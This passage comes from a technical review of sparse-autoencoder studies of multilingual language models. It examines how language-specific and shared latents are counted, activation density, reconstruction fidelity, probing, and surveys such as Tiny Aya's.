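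A latent can count as Turkish-specific and still fire on English, because the rule only requires its English rate to be less than half its Turkish rate. Many such latents, each firing occasionally on English, can together outscore the few English latents. Andrylie and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards languages with more latents. They expect the bias to be worse in JumpReLU dictionaries, because these don't limit the number of active latents per token. They also suggest that both the models and the dictionaries may handle Turkish poorly.

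English latents may be too fine, or many general latents may fire most often on English and at more than half that rate on other languages, so they count as shared under the rule. The second explanation would fit Wong and colleagues' suspicion that English is entangled with general concepts. Lowering the frequency threshold should reveal more English latents if they are too fine, but not if they are general.

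### Ranking latents by mean activation

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid a frequency threshold altogether. They used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. For each latent *f* and language $\ell$, they compared the mean activation μ in that language with the average of its means in the other languages:

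$$\nu_\ell(f) = \mu_\ell(f) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m \neq \ell}\mu_m(f)$$

Here *K*, the number of languages, is ten. They calculated ν from 100 translated sentences per language and ranked the latents by it. In most languages, the first latent scored far above the rest, and in some the second also stood out. This held for languages such as Thai and Korean, although the dictionaries were probably trained on little text in either.

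The ranking finds the best candidates in each language, but it can't be used to count them, because every language has a top latent, even in a dictionary that covers it badly. The score also depends on absolute activation strength, so a latent with a mean activation of 10 in Thai and 5 in every other language scores 5, while one with a mean of 4 in Thai and 0 elsewhere scores 4. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French latent was also among the top two for Spanish.

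To check whether the latents matter to the model, Deng and colleagues removed their directions from the activations:

$$x' = x - \hat d\,\hat d^{\top}x$$

where $\hat d$ is the latent's decoder direction scaled to length 1. Removing the top two for a language increased the prediction error much more on text in that language than on other text. In some layers, removing two French latents together had a larger effect on French than the two separate effects combined.

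This is good evidence that the latents match real features. The operation removes everything along a latent's direction, whether or not the latent fires, so the result doesn't depend on the dictionary's thresholds. But the operation can't test features for which the dictionary has no direction.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether such latents only recognise characteristic words. They took sentences ending in a noun and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish latents more after a Spanish beginning than they did alone, and activated their own language's latents less. The latents therefore reflect the language of the surrounding text as well as the word itself. An English-heavy dictionary seems to capture this general language signal reliably, at least for widely used languages, but it is harder to determine what else it captures.

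Deng and colleagues left English out of these later experiments because it often behaves differently from other languages. Their results therefore can't show whether English has no latents of its own or has some that don't meet the rule used by Andrylie and colleagues.

### Weaker activations and their cause

Sin and colleagues measured how strongly latents fire instead of counting them, and found the gap described earlier, of up to 26% between high-resource languages and others. They attribute the gap to the model, which they think encodes the other languages more weakly. But they used one Gemma Scope dictionary per layer for all languages, and languages scarcer in the model's training text were probably scarcer in the dictionary's too.

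In one sense, the model must be responsible. A fixed dictionary always gives the same output for the same input, so if the latents respond differently to Malayalam and Spanish, the model's activations must differ as well. But a difference in activations is not necessarily a weakness. Before the offset and threshold, the contribution of a feature to a latent's activation is

$$e \cdot v_\ell = \lVert e \rVert\,\lVert v_\ell \rVert\cos\theta_\ell$$

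where *e* is the latent's encoder direction, $v_\ell$ is the vector with which the model represents the feature in language $\ell$, and $\theta_\ell$ is the angle between them. A 26% drop could mean that the vector is 26% shorter in Malayalam. It could equally mean that the vector has the same length but points about 42 degrees away from the latent's encoder direction, while the Spanish vector lines up with it. The model would then represent the feature just as strongly in both languages, and the latent would favour Spanish because of the text on which the dictionary was trained.

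A dictionary trained mainly on Malayalam would help to show why Malayalam has lower feature activations. If the model encodes Malayalam weakly, its activations should still be lower in the new dictionary. If the cause is the direction of the original dictionary's features, the gap should shrink or reverse. With one dictionary, researchers see only the product of the activation vector's length and its cosine with the feature direction.

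The average gap would also be about the same whether a quarter of the latents fell below their thresholds in Malayalam and the rest fired normally, or every latent fired a quarter more weakly. Only the first case would remove latents from a count.

As further evidence, Sin and colleagues report that the model performs worse in the languages with weaker activations. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 2B answered 54% correctly in English and 26% in both Marathi and Malayalam. Scarce training text in those languages could cause poor performance and also leave the dictionary with few examples of them, so the correlation fits either explanation.

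The other is a fine-tuning experiment in which the researchers trained the model to bring its activation vectors on translations closer to those on the English originals, without changing the dictionary. At layer 20, feature activations rose by 88% in Malayalam, 86% in Hindi and 94% in Marathi. But this training makes the vectors more like the English ones in both length and direction, so feature activations would rise whether the vectors had been too short or had pointed in another direction. They also rose by 70% in Russian and 67% in Chinese, which belong to the high-resource group.

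After a short round of fine-tuning, Malayalam accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by 1.44 points, from barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. One might expect a large improvement if weak activations had caused the poor performance, so this result is weak support for the claim that the activation gap matters. It doesn't rule out a weakness in the model, because such brief fine-tuning may not supply knowledge the model lacks.

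The researchers also compared activations directly, without the dictionary, and got mixed results. In the middle layers, only Malayalam and Marathi fell below a cosine similarity of 0.8 with English. Hindi, Catalan and Indonesian, which are also in the group with weaker latents, therefore look much like Spanish on this measure. However, a few very strong directions can dominate cosine similarity, so it could easily fail to reflect weak encoding of finer features.

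### Reconstruction in each language

A first step towards separating the two kinds of gap is to measure how much of the model's activity the dictionary reproduces in each language. For language $\ell$, explained variance is

$$\mathrm{EV}_\ell = 1 - \frac{\sum_{x \in \ell}\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\sum_{x \in \ell}\lVert x - \bar x_\ell\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar x_\ell$ is the mean activation in that language. Using the mean over all languages instead could hide a serious gap. Suppose 80% of the variation on Thai text, measured from the overall mean, is a constant offset that marks the text as Thai. A dictionary that reproduces the offset and half of everything else has an explained variance of 90% by the overall mean but only 50% by the Thai mean. The surveys suggest that dictionaries are good at capturing such offsets, so the choice could matter a lot.

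Explained variance treats all variation as equally important. Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, let the model continue, and record its prediction loss. They compare this with the normal loss and with the loss after removing the layer's activations:

$$R_\ell = \frac{L_{\mathrm{removed}} - L_{\mathrm{reconstructed}}}{L_{\mathrm{removed}} - L_{\mathrm{normal}}}$$

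Suppose a model's loss in both English and Thai is 2.5 normally and 10.5 without the activations. If replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raises the loss to 2.7 in English and 3.7 in Thai, the loss recovered is 97.5% in English and 85% in Thai. The increase is six times as large in Thai, which is easy to miss from the percentages alone, so surveys should report the raw increase as well. Languages also differ in how many tokens they need for the same content, so the total increase over a translated sentence is safer to compare than the increase per token.

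If explained variance were low in Thai and the loss rose substantially, the dictionary would be omitting something the model uses to predict Thai. If explained variance were low but the loss hardly changed, the omitted part would matter little for prediction. Similar scores in every language would rule out a large gap but not a small one, as Kissane and colleagues' results for the refusal direction show. Scores could also be high in a language the model barely knows, because there may be little structure to reproduce.

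Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, show how much reconstruction quality varies between public dictionaries. They calculated fidelity, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error's length to the activation's length. Fidelity limits what an analysis of latents can establish, because such an analysis leaves out whatever is in the error.

| Dictionaries | Model | Fidelity | Error as a share of squared length |
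|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.90–0.96 | 0.2–1% |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.45–0.73 | 7–30% |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26–0.55 | 20–55% |

The last column is calculated from the fidelities and is closer to the usual measure of reconstruction error. All the values come from the last token of a prompt (the colon after a language name or after "Answer"), and Qian and Scherrer do not break them down by language, so the values can't show whether Llama Scope reconstructs Thai worse than English. There may also be a problem with the scale of Llama Scope's activations, as suspected in the steering experiments, which could have lowered its fidelity here.

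The same experiment gave very different results with dictionaries of different reconstruction fidelity. Qian and Scherrer took activations from prompts that the model translated well into English and copied them into prompts for another language, which made the model switch to English. They then repeated the experiment, removing the latents peculiar to each sentence before copying. With Gemma Scope 2, between 60% and 91% of the outputs still switched, depending on the language pair. With Qwen-Scope, the share fell from 63% to 29%, the same as after removing random latents. The researchers conclude that the Qwen result was mostly due to reconstruction error.

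They found no latent exclusive to one language with Llama Scope. But Zwirner and colleagues had used single Llama Scope latents to steer the same model into German, French and Japanese, and Deng and colleagues had found language-specific latents in ordinary text. A search at one poorly reconstructed position can therefore miss latents that the dictionary contains. Researchers who use Llama Scope for surveys should report reconstruction fidelity at the tokens they analyse before treating an absence as meaningful.

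A high-fidelity dictionary can still fail to represent a signal in a small set of latents, even when the model clearly has that signal. In Gemma 3 4B, copying a full activation at the layer where the language switch begins put 76% to 97% of outputs into English, but adding or removing selected language latents at the same layer left the share at its original 0% to 5%. The 50 most relevant latents captured about 80% of the direction responsible for the switch at layer 13, but only about half at layers 15 and 16. Using 100 latents raised the layer 15 figure only from 48% to 54%.

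The pattern reversed in later layers, with 50 latents at layers 24 and 25 capturing over 90% of the direction that separates Norwegian Nynorsk from Swedish, or Ukrainian from Russian. But even copying the full activation changed the output language in only 6% to 7% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% without copying. The choice between such close languages may depend on activations at other tokens. Finding a latent for a language distinction therefore doesn't establish that the model uses it at that point.

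### Probing the activation, the reconstruction and the error

Fidelity and explained variance don't show which concept is missing. To find out, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as "plural noun" in a list of numbers. Each activation is the sum of its reconstruction and the leftover error, so they can train a separate probe on each of the three.

| Raw activation | Reconstruction | Leftover error | Most likely meaning |
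|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model lacks the concept in this language, or doesn't store it in a form that a simple probe can read |
| Works | Works | Fails | The dictionary keeps the concept, perhaps spread over several latents |
| Works | Fails | Works | The concept is a missing feature |
| Works | Works | Works | The dictionary captures part of the concept, or the activation stores it more than once |
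| Works | Fails | Fails | The concept is split too thinly between the two parts, or the probe had too few examples |

If the second row applies and no single latent fires on Thai plurals, a count of latents is wrong about Thai although the information is there. To see how a concept divides between the two parts, researchers can apply the probe trained on raw activations to both. If *w* is the probe's direction and Δ is the difference between the mean vectors for plural and singular nouns, then

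$$w \cdot \Delta x = w \cdot \Delta \hat x + w \cdot \Delta(x - \hat x)$$

If the first term on the right makes up 90% of the total in English and 30% in Thai, the model distinguishes plurals in both languages, but the dictionary preserves most of the distinction only in English.

A probe for Yoruba plurals, for example, could succeed by detecting the word *àwọn* even if the model doesn't represent plurality. Testing the probe on words and sentence patterns left out of its training examples would reduce this risk. It would also help to train a probe on English and test it on Yoruba. If that works, the two languages share a direction. If only a probe trained on Yoruba works, the model stores the information differently in Yoruba, and a dictionary with separate latents for the two languages would be correct.

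Qian and Scherrer's measurement of the switch to English comes close to this test. They took a direction from raw activations, showed that it affects the output, and found that the leading latents capture only half of it. They did not look for the direction separately in the full reconstruction and in the error, so the other half could be missing from the dictionary or spread over hundreds of weaker latents.

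### Retraining with more text in one language

The most direct way to test whether a missing latent is due to the dictionary or the model is to retrain the dictionary with more text in the language concerned, keeping the model, width and sparsity settings the same. For example, if latents for Thai plurals appear and Thai reconstruction improves, the original dictionary had a gap. If they don't appear but a probe can detect the concept in the raw activations, the dictionary may be too small, or the model may not store the concept as a single direction. If the probe also fails, the latents are more likely missing because of the model.

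How much a negative result shows depends on how much text was added. By the rule of thumb, a dictionary with 131,072 living latents would learn a latent that fires on 0.1% of Thai tokens once Thai makes up about 0.8% of the training text, so finding no new latent after raising Thai from zero to 0.1% would show very little. Training separate dictionaries with 0.1%, 1% and 10% Thai would be much more informative, especially if the latents appeared near the predicted share. Each mix would need at least two random seeds, because a single new latent could appear by chance.

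Adding Thai while keeping the total amount of text fixed removes some English, so the researchers would have to measure English again. A dictionary trained on more Thai will divide Thai text more finely whether or not the divisions affect the model's output, so the researchers should also check that any new latents do affect it, for example by removing their directions as Deng and colleagues did.

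Kissane and colleagues ran this kind of test on a topic, refusal, instead of a language, and found a gap in the dictionary trained on the Pile. For languages, running the probes on Al Ghussin and colleagues' two suites would show whether an English-only dictionary loses, for example, Hindi plurals that the 21-language one keeps. It would not answer the question for Malayalam, which would need a new dictionary for Gemma 2 2B.

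## Feature surveys with dictionaries trained on many languages

Training a dictionary on equal amounts of text in every language should prevent the most obvious of these gaps. The Tiny Aya survey is the broadest count from such a dictionary. Shaikh and colleagues published it on Cohere Labs' community blog in July 2026, without peer review.

### The Tiny Aya survey

Tiny Aya is a 3.35-billion-parameter model with four variants built on a common base. Global covers all the languages, while Fire is tuned for South Asia, Earth for Africa and West Asia, and Water for East and South-East Asia. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each variant at layer 28 of 36, using text balanced over 61 languages. They then ran the dictionaries on about 1,000 translated FLORES-200 sentences in each of 61 languages and sorted the latents into the four classes described earlier.

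| Variant | Universal | Script-specific | Language-specific | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 12,504 (76%) | 975 | 226 | 2,640 |
| Fire | 12,909 (79%) | 717 | 233 | 2,504 |
| Earth | 12,631 (77%) | 844 | 197 | 2,680 |
| Water | 12,518 (76%) | 832 | 203 | 2,791 |

Each row adds up to slightly less than 16,384, presumably because 20 to 40 latents in each dictionary never fired on these sentences.

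The researchers checked a few latents by hand. One fires on the Javanese relative pronoun *sing*, one on Nepali verb endings, and one on nearly all text in Thai script. A universal latent fires on ordinal numbers in six scripts. Many of the automatic labels were less reliable. For example, a latent labelled as Japanese politeness fired most strongly on a Tamil token, which could be due to a bad label or merging.

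A latent counts as "universal" if its entropy across scripts is at least 0.70, which may not require it to fire in most of them. Tiny Aya's languages use roughly 20 scripts. If the measure treats each script separately, a latent that fires equally in nine scripts and never in the other eleven has an entropy of 0.73 and qualifies.

### Activation density

The largest surprise was how much activation density varies between languages.

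| Language | Latents per token (Global) |
|---|---|
| Irish | 645 |
| Welsh | 398 |
| Malagasy, Yoruba | 218 |
| Maltese, Polish | 215 |
| English | 143 |
| Nepali | 105 |
| Hindi | 103 |
| Marathi | 101 |
| Gujarati | 90 |

Without Irish and Welsh, the highest density is still about 2.4 times the lowest. Shaikh and colleagues argue that the tokenizer is not the main cause. If it were, they would expect languages whose words split into more tokens to have higher densities, but the correlation is slightly negative (−0.16) and, with 61 languages, too weak to distinguish from zero.

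The opposite expectation seems just as reasonable, because a shorter token carries less content and so might need fewer latents. Gujarati has about 74 active latents per character, compared with about 30 for European languages, which implies that a Gujarati token covers only 1.2 characters. A Gujarati sentence could therefore produce more than twice as many firings as a European translation with the same number of characters, even though Gujarati has the fewest active latents per token. Irish stands out on both measures, with about 223 active latents per character.

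The researchers don't claim to know what density means. The model may do more computation in some languages, or its activity there may be more redundant. The dictionary may also need more weak latents to reconstruct activations in some languages. Measuring explained variance for each language would help test the last possibility.

Higher density doesn't necessarily mean better output. In a separate test of 30 answers that the Global variant wrote to Thai prompts, the Thai latents fired about as strongly on poor answers as on good ones (a correlation of 0.05). In one answer, the model described Ayutthaya, Thailand's former capital, as an Indian television actress. With only 30 answers, the test can rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

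### Equal firing budgets

High density distorted the first count of language-specific latents: 752 of the 941 latents (80%) that qualified under the plain 60% rule were Irish. Shaikh and colleagues then applied the equal firing budgets described earlier.

As an invented example, suppose the counting text has 1,000 tokens each of Irish, English and Gujarati, and an average token activates 600, 150 and 100 latents respectively. The latents then fire a total of 600,000 times in Irish, 150,000 in English and 100,000 in Gujarati. The table gives the results for three latents, with the languages in the same order.

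| Latent | Tokens on which it fires | Plain shares | Shares with equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 / 75 / 50 | 71% / 18% / 12% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| B | 300 / 5 / 0 | 98% / 2% / 0% | 94% / 6% / 0% |
| C | 90 / 10 / 60 | 56% / 6% / 38% | 18% / 8% / 73% |

Latent A fires more in Irish only because latents in general do. It counts as Irish under the plain rule but as evenly shared under the corrected rule. Latent B is Irish under both rules. Latent C has no language under the plain rule but becomes a Gujarati latent after the correction, because its 60 firings in Gujarati are a larger share of that language's small total than its 90 firings in Irish are of the Irish total.

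In the Global dictionary, the correction reduced the number of language-specific latents from 941 to 226, and the number for Irish from 752 to 93. Irish still accounts for 41% of the total, and Irish and Welsh together account for 52%. Of the 61 languages, 40 have one such latent or none. The researchers therefore advise against relying on the counts for individual languages.

Density alone can't explain the original Irish count, which they call an artefact of density. With 61 languages, a latent has 60% of its firing in Irish only if it fires about 90 times as often in Irish as in the average other language. Irish has only about 4.6 times the average density, so a latent that fired in proportion to density would have 7% of its firing in Irish.

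If the other languages have roughly average densities and similar numbers of tokens, the corrected rule labels a latent Irish only if about 87% of its raw firing is in Irish. The 659 latents that lost their Irish label would then have between 60% and 87%. Even after allowing for density, they fire at least 20 times as often in Irish as in the average other language, so most people would call them Irish.

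These latents may also cause Irish's high density. An Irish token activates about 500 more latents than the average token, and the 752 latents would account for the whole excess if each fired on two thirds of Irish tokens. The dictionary could, for example, have split one strong signal for "this is Irish" among hundreds of latents that fire together. Checking how often the 752 latents fire on the same tokens would test this. If they usually fire together, the number of Irish latents is weak evidence of how many Irish features the model has.

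The correction was still worthwhile, because the plain count would have made it look as if Tiny Aya has far more machinery for Irish than for any other language. But both counts depend heavily on the 60% cut-off, and the researchers did not try other values. The full distribution of shares would be more informative than the number of latents above one cut-off.

### How far to trust the 76%

The correction accounts for differences in density but not for the dictionary's size. By the rule of thumb from Anthropic's dictionaries, 16,384 living latents are enough for features that appear on at least one training token in about 16,000. In balanced text, a feature common to all 61 languages meets this threshold if it appears on one token in 16,000 in each of them, while a feature of only one language has to appear on one in 270 of that language's tokens. Balanced text therefore still favours shared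 features, and more strongly than in the invented model with ten languages.

We would therefore expect a dictionary of this size to have a large class of universal features, even if the model also had thousands of rarer language-specific ones. The low rate of dead latents, 0.1%, fits this explanation. With 61 languages to cover, there are far more possible features than latents, so nearly every latent is used. The low dead rate therefore doesn't show that the dictionary is large enough.

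But size can't be the whole explanation. A few dozen English words each account for at least one token in 270, and other languages have common words of their own. The rule of thumb would allow each language dozens of latents for these words, not one or none. Perhaps layer 28 represents the German *und* and its Thai equivalent in much the same way. Or the dictionary may have separate latents for them, which the counting rule puts in another class.

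The loose thresholds could have this effect. At an L0 of about 140 instead of the trained 64, over half of the counted firings exceed the number allowed in training. Suppose a latent fires strongly on 10% of Thai tokens and weakly on 1% of tokens in every other language. Only 14% of its firing is then in Thai, and its entropy across 20 scripts is about 0.86 if scripts are weighted equally, so it would be universal under the rule. If a stricter threshold removed the weak firings, it would be specific to Thai.

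The researchers are more confident that most latents are shared than they are in the exact figure of 76%. That seems reasonable for these dictionaries, but saying that most of their latents are shared is a weaker claim than saying that three quarters of the model's features are universal. Repeating the count at an L0 of 64 would show how many of the 12,504 latents depend on weak firings, and wouldn't require any new training.

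The survey also covers only one layer, one dictionary width and one random seed for each variant. That layer, layer 28, is in the final third of the model. Harrasse and colleagues found with their balanced transcoders that sharing varies a lot between layers, so the figure for Tiny Aya as a whole could be higher or lower.

### Languages missing from balanced text

"Balanced" refers only to the languages in the training text. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base* lists all six African languages missing from the dictionaries' training data, including Zulu, as supported by the model. The lack of Zulu latents is therefore no evidence that Tiny Aya lacks Zulu features. The model supports at least 70 languages and the dictionaries cover 61, so at least three others must also be missing.

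Shaikh and colleagues looked for signs that each variant had more latents for the languages of its region, and found none. The gaps in the test's language coverage matter most for the Earth variant, which specialises in Africa and West Asia, because the test left out some of its most important languages. Shaikh and colleagues treat that result as provisional and use Yoruba and Amharic, among others, to study languages with little training text.

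FLORES-200 includes all six missing languages, so researchers could use it to measure how well the existing dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations in those languages. Comparing Zulu with Swahili would be a good start, because the two are related and Swahili is not reported missing. If reconstruction were much worse in Zulu, the dictionary would probably lack something the model uses. Similar scores would suggest that latents learned from other languages cover most of the model's activity on Zulu text, although they could still miss details of Zulu grammar.

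### The four variants

The classes are nearly the same size in all four variants. The survey was meant to find out whether tuning a model for one region creates new features or changes how it uses existing ones. Similar counts fit the second possibility but can't establish it, because separately trained dictionaries have no common numbering. Two variants could each have about 200 language-specific latents and share none of them.

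Shaikh and colleagues plan a follow-up study with crosscoders, but it does not seem to have appeared yet. The choice of activation rule will matter in that study. According to *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare models, an L1 penalty can make shared latents look specific to one model. That paper instead uses BatchTopK, which was also used to train the existing Tiny Aya dictionaries.

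A crosscoder between variants would also leave the main problem with the 76% figure unsolved. It could show that Global and Earth have the same Yoruba latent, but not how many Yoruba features have no latent in either.

### Grammatical concepts in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B

A multilingual model's dictionary may be trained mostly on English text. Brinkmann and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B, which learned mostly from English, with Aya-23-8B, which Cohere built for 23 languages. They trained each model's dictionary on 250 million tokens from the Pile, which is mostly English. Their results for both models are therefore evidence about English-heavy dictionaries.

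The two dictionaries have the same design and training settings, with eight latents per activation dimension. They use a gated activation rule, which determines whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates.

To check how well the Llama dictionary works in nine languages, the researchers calculated loss recovered, the measure defined in the previous section.

| Language | Loss recovered |
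|---|---|
| French | 92.9% |
| English | 92.6% |
| Indonesian | 92.1% |
| German | 90.3% |
| Dutch | 90.0% |
| Japanese | 87.6% |
| Finnish | 85.8% |
| Turkish | 85.2% |
| Chinese | 81.2% |

These are among the few published figures on how an English-heavy dictionary performs in individual languages. The unrecovered part is 18.8% in Chinese, two and a half times the 7.4% in English, so the dictionary captures less of what the model uses to predict Chinese. But it does slightly better in French than in English, and nearly as well in Indonesian, so the results don't split simply into English and everything else. There is no balanced dictionary for the same layer to compare it with, so the Chinese gap could come from the dictionary's training text or from how Llama represents Chinese.

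### Measuring overlap between grammatical concepts

Brinkmann and colleagues counted only the latents that most influenced probes for grammatical concepts, rather than every latent that fires. They trained a probe on the model's raw activations at the middle layer for each combination of language and concept, such as past tense in Turkish. They then estimated how much each latent influenced the probe's answer, kept the 32 most influential, and calculated what proportion of these latents different languages shared.

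The overlap was as high as 50% for some concepts. For two languages, this means that about 21 of the 32 latents are the same. Two random sets of 32 from a dictionary with about 33,000 latents would rarely share even one. One Llama latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

A better baseline is the overlap between different concepts, which averaged 13.9% among the multilingual latents. Some pairs overlapped much more, such as masculine gender and singular number at 40.6%, as one might expect when the same word ending often marks both. So part of the overlap between languages could come from latents that respond to grammar in general.

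The 50% figure is the top of the range, not the fraction of features shared in the model as a whole. Most of the influential latents matter in only a few languages, and a small number matter in nearly all. The rule also always picks 32 latents per probe. If an English-heavy dictionary has no latents for the peculiarities of Turkish tense, more of the 32 will be general tense latents, and Turkish will seem to share more with other languages than it does in the model.

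### Removing the multilingual latents

To see whether the shared latents matter, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every latent that was among the top 32 in at least two languages. The probes' average accuracy for Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these latents lowered accuracy almost as far, to 64%. Removing the latents that mattered in only one language had much less effect.

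This is better evidence than the overlap, because the probes read the model's raw activations. If the model stored Turkish plurals in a separate direction and the dictionary had no latent for it, that direction would end up in the reconstruction error. The Turkish probe should then have kept working, provided the researchers left the error in place, as they did in a later experiment. A large fall in accuracy therefore suggests that the probes depended mostly on the information in the shared latents.

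The comparison between groups of latents is less convincing. The ranking of multilingual latents depends partly on the strength of their effect, so the top quarter contains many of the strongest by design. A fair test would compare multilingual and single-language latents with equally strong effects.

Near-chance accuracy also doesn't prove that the information is gone. Removing several strong latents can shift all the activations in one direction, so that the original probe classifies every sentence as plural and is right half the time. If a new probe trained on the altered activations also failed, that would be much stronger evidence.

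In another test, the researchers increased the activation of a single latent while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and usually left other grammatical properties the same. For some concepts one latent was not enough, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language. The results support the view that the languages share these latents' directions. But the researchers chose the latents because they were multilingual, so the experiment can't show how common shared directions are.

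### Are the two models comparable?

Brinkmann and colleagues found similar overlap in Llama and Aya for most concepts. They conclude that training a large model on mostly English text can produce grammatical abstractions that generalise across languages just as well as those from training balanced across languages.

Training both dictionaries on the same corpus is a strength of the design, because the language mix would not be an obvious explanation for a difference in the overlaps. But the overlaps are similar, and the shared corpus could have produced this. It is English-heavy, so both dictionaries learn mainly the features that occur in English. Even if Aya had many more grammatical features specific to Turkish or Korean than Llama did, both dictionaries would probably lack latents for them, and the two models would look alike.

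The same sparsity penalty could also leave a different number of latents active in each dictionary if Aya's activations are larger or smaller than Llama's. The researchers published loss recovered only for Llama, so it isn't clear whether Aya's dictionary works equally well, especially in languages other than English.

The comparison is therefore confounded, although not by a difference between the dictionaries' training texts. The removal experiment reduces the concern for the concepts tested, because its probes don't depend on which latents the dictionary has. Aya may still have other language-specific features that nobody probed for. Training both dictionaries again on text in all 23 languages would address this. The original probes and dictionaries took less than a week on one server with eight graphics cards, so a second set would not take much compute.

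### Dictionaries trained on two to ten languages

Tiny Aya's 76% appears to be the only published fraction of shared features from a dictionary whose training data was balanced across dozens of languages. Several smaller studies also used multilingual text, though most had other aims.

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) studied llm-jp-3-1.8B at six stages of its training. The model was trained on 950 billion tokens of English, 592 billion of Japanese, and some code. For each stage, the researchers trained a separate dictionary with 32,768 latents on Wikipedia text that was half Japanese and half English.

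This design avoids two of the problems in the Tiny Aya survey. The dictionaries use TopK with 32 active latents per token, so neither language can have a much higher density than the other. With only two languages, a shared feature is twice as frequent as a comparable single-language feature, instead of 61 times as frequent. The researchers also scaled all activations to the same length before training, so a language with longer activation vectors could not dominate the loss.

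A latent counted as English or Japanese if at least 90% of the text that activated it most strongly was in that language, and as mixed otherwise. Most latents were mixed early in training. The mixed share then fell as single-language latents became more common, and later rose again. The early mixed latents fired on seemingly random fragments, whereas the late ones often responded to the same meaning in both languages, such as the definition of a term.

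Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model learns each language separately before connecting the two. Every dictionary had the same language mix and size, so neither can directly explain the change. Shared fractions can be misleading early in training. A latent that fires at random on balanced text will almost never reach 90% in one language, so a barely trained model can seem to share nearly everything. A count should include some check that the latents mean something.

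*Crosscoding Through Time* reports that during the training of BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, latents tied to particular tokens and languages gradually gave way to more universal ones. The crosscoders were trained on 400 million tokens in ten languages, in proportion to each language's share of the model's training text.

This evidence is narrower than Inaba's. The study covers subject–verb agreement and examines only the ten latents with the largest effect at each stage, so it doesn't estimate a share of all latents. The proportional mix also gives smaller languages fewer chances to get latents. This can't easily explain a change over time, because one crosscoder covers several stages of the model, but it could hide language-specific features that a smaller language keeps to the end. The crosscoder's L1-type sparsity penalty could also make some latents look more specific to one stage than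 they are.

*LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) trains a multilingual dictionary on text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as a single vector. It then removes language-associated latents so that a search can find relevant documents in any language.

Bhatia and colleagues compared their crosscoder for parliamentary text with an ordinary dictionary trained on the same five languages pooled together. The crosscoder left 4% of the variance unexplained and the pooled dictionary 7%. They differed much more in how well changes in their latents correlated with independently measured changes in the languages, such as the use of tenses. The correlation was 0.72 for the crosscoder and 0.28 for the pooled dictionary, about the same as for the raw embeddings. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct several languages well but organise them in a way that is little use for comparing them.
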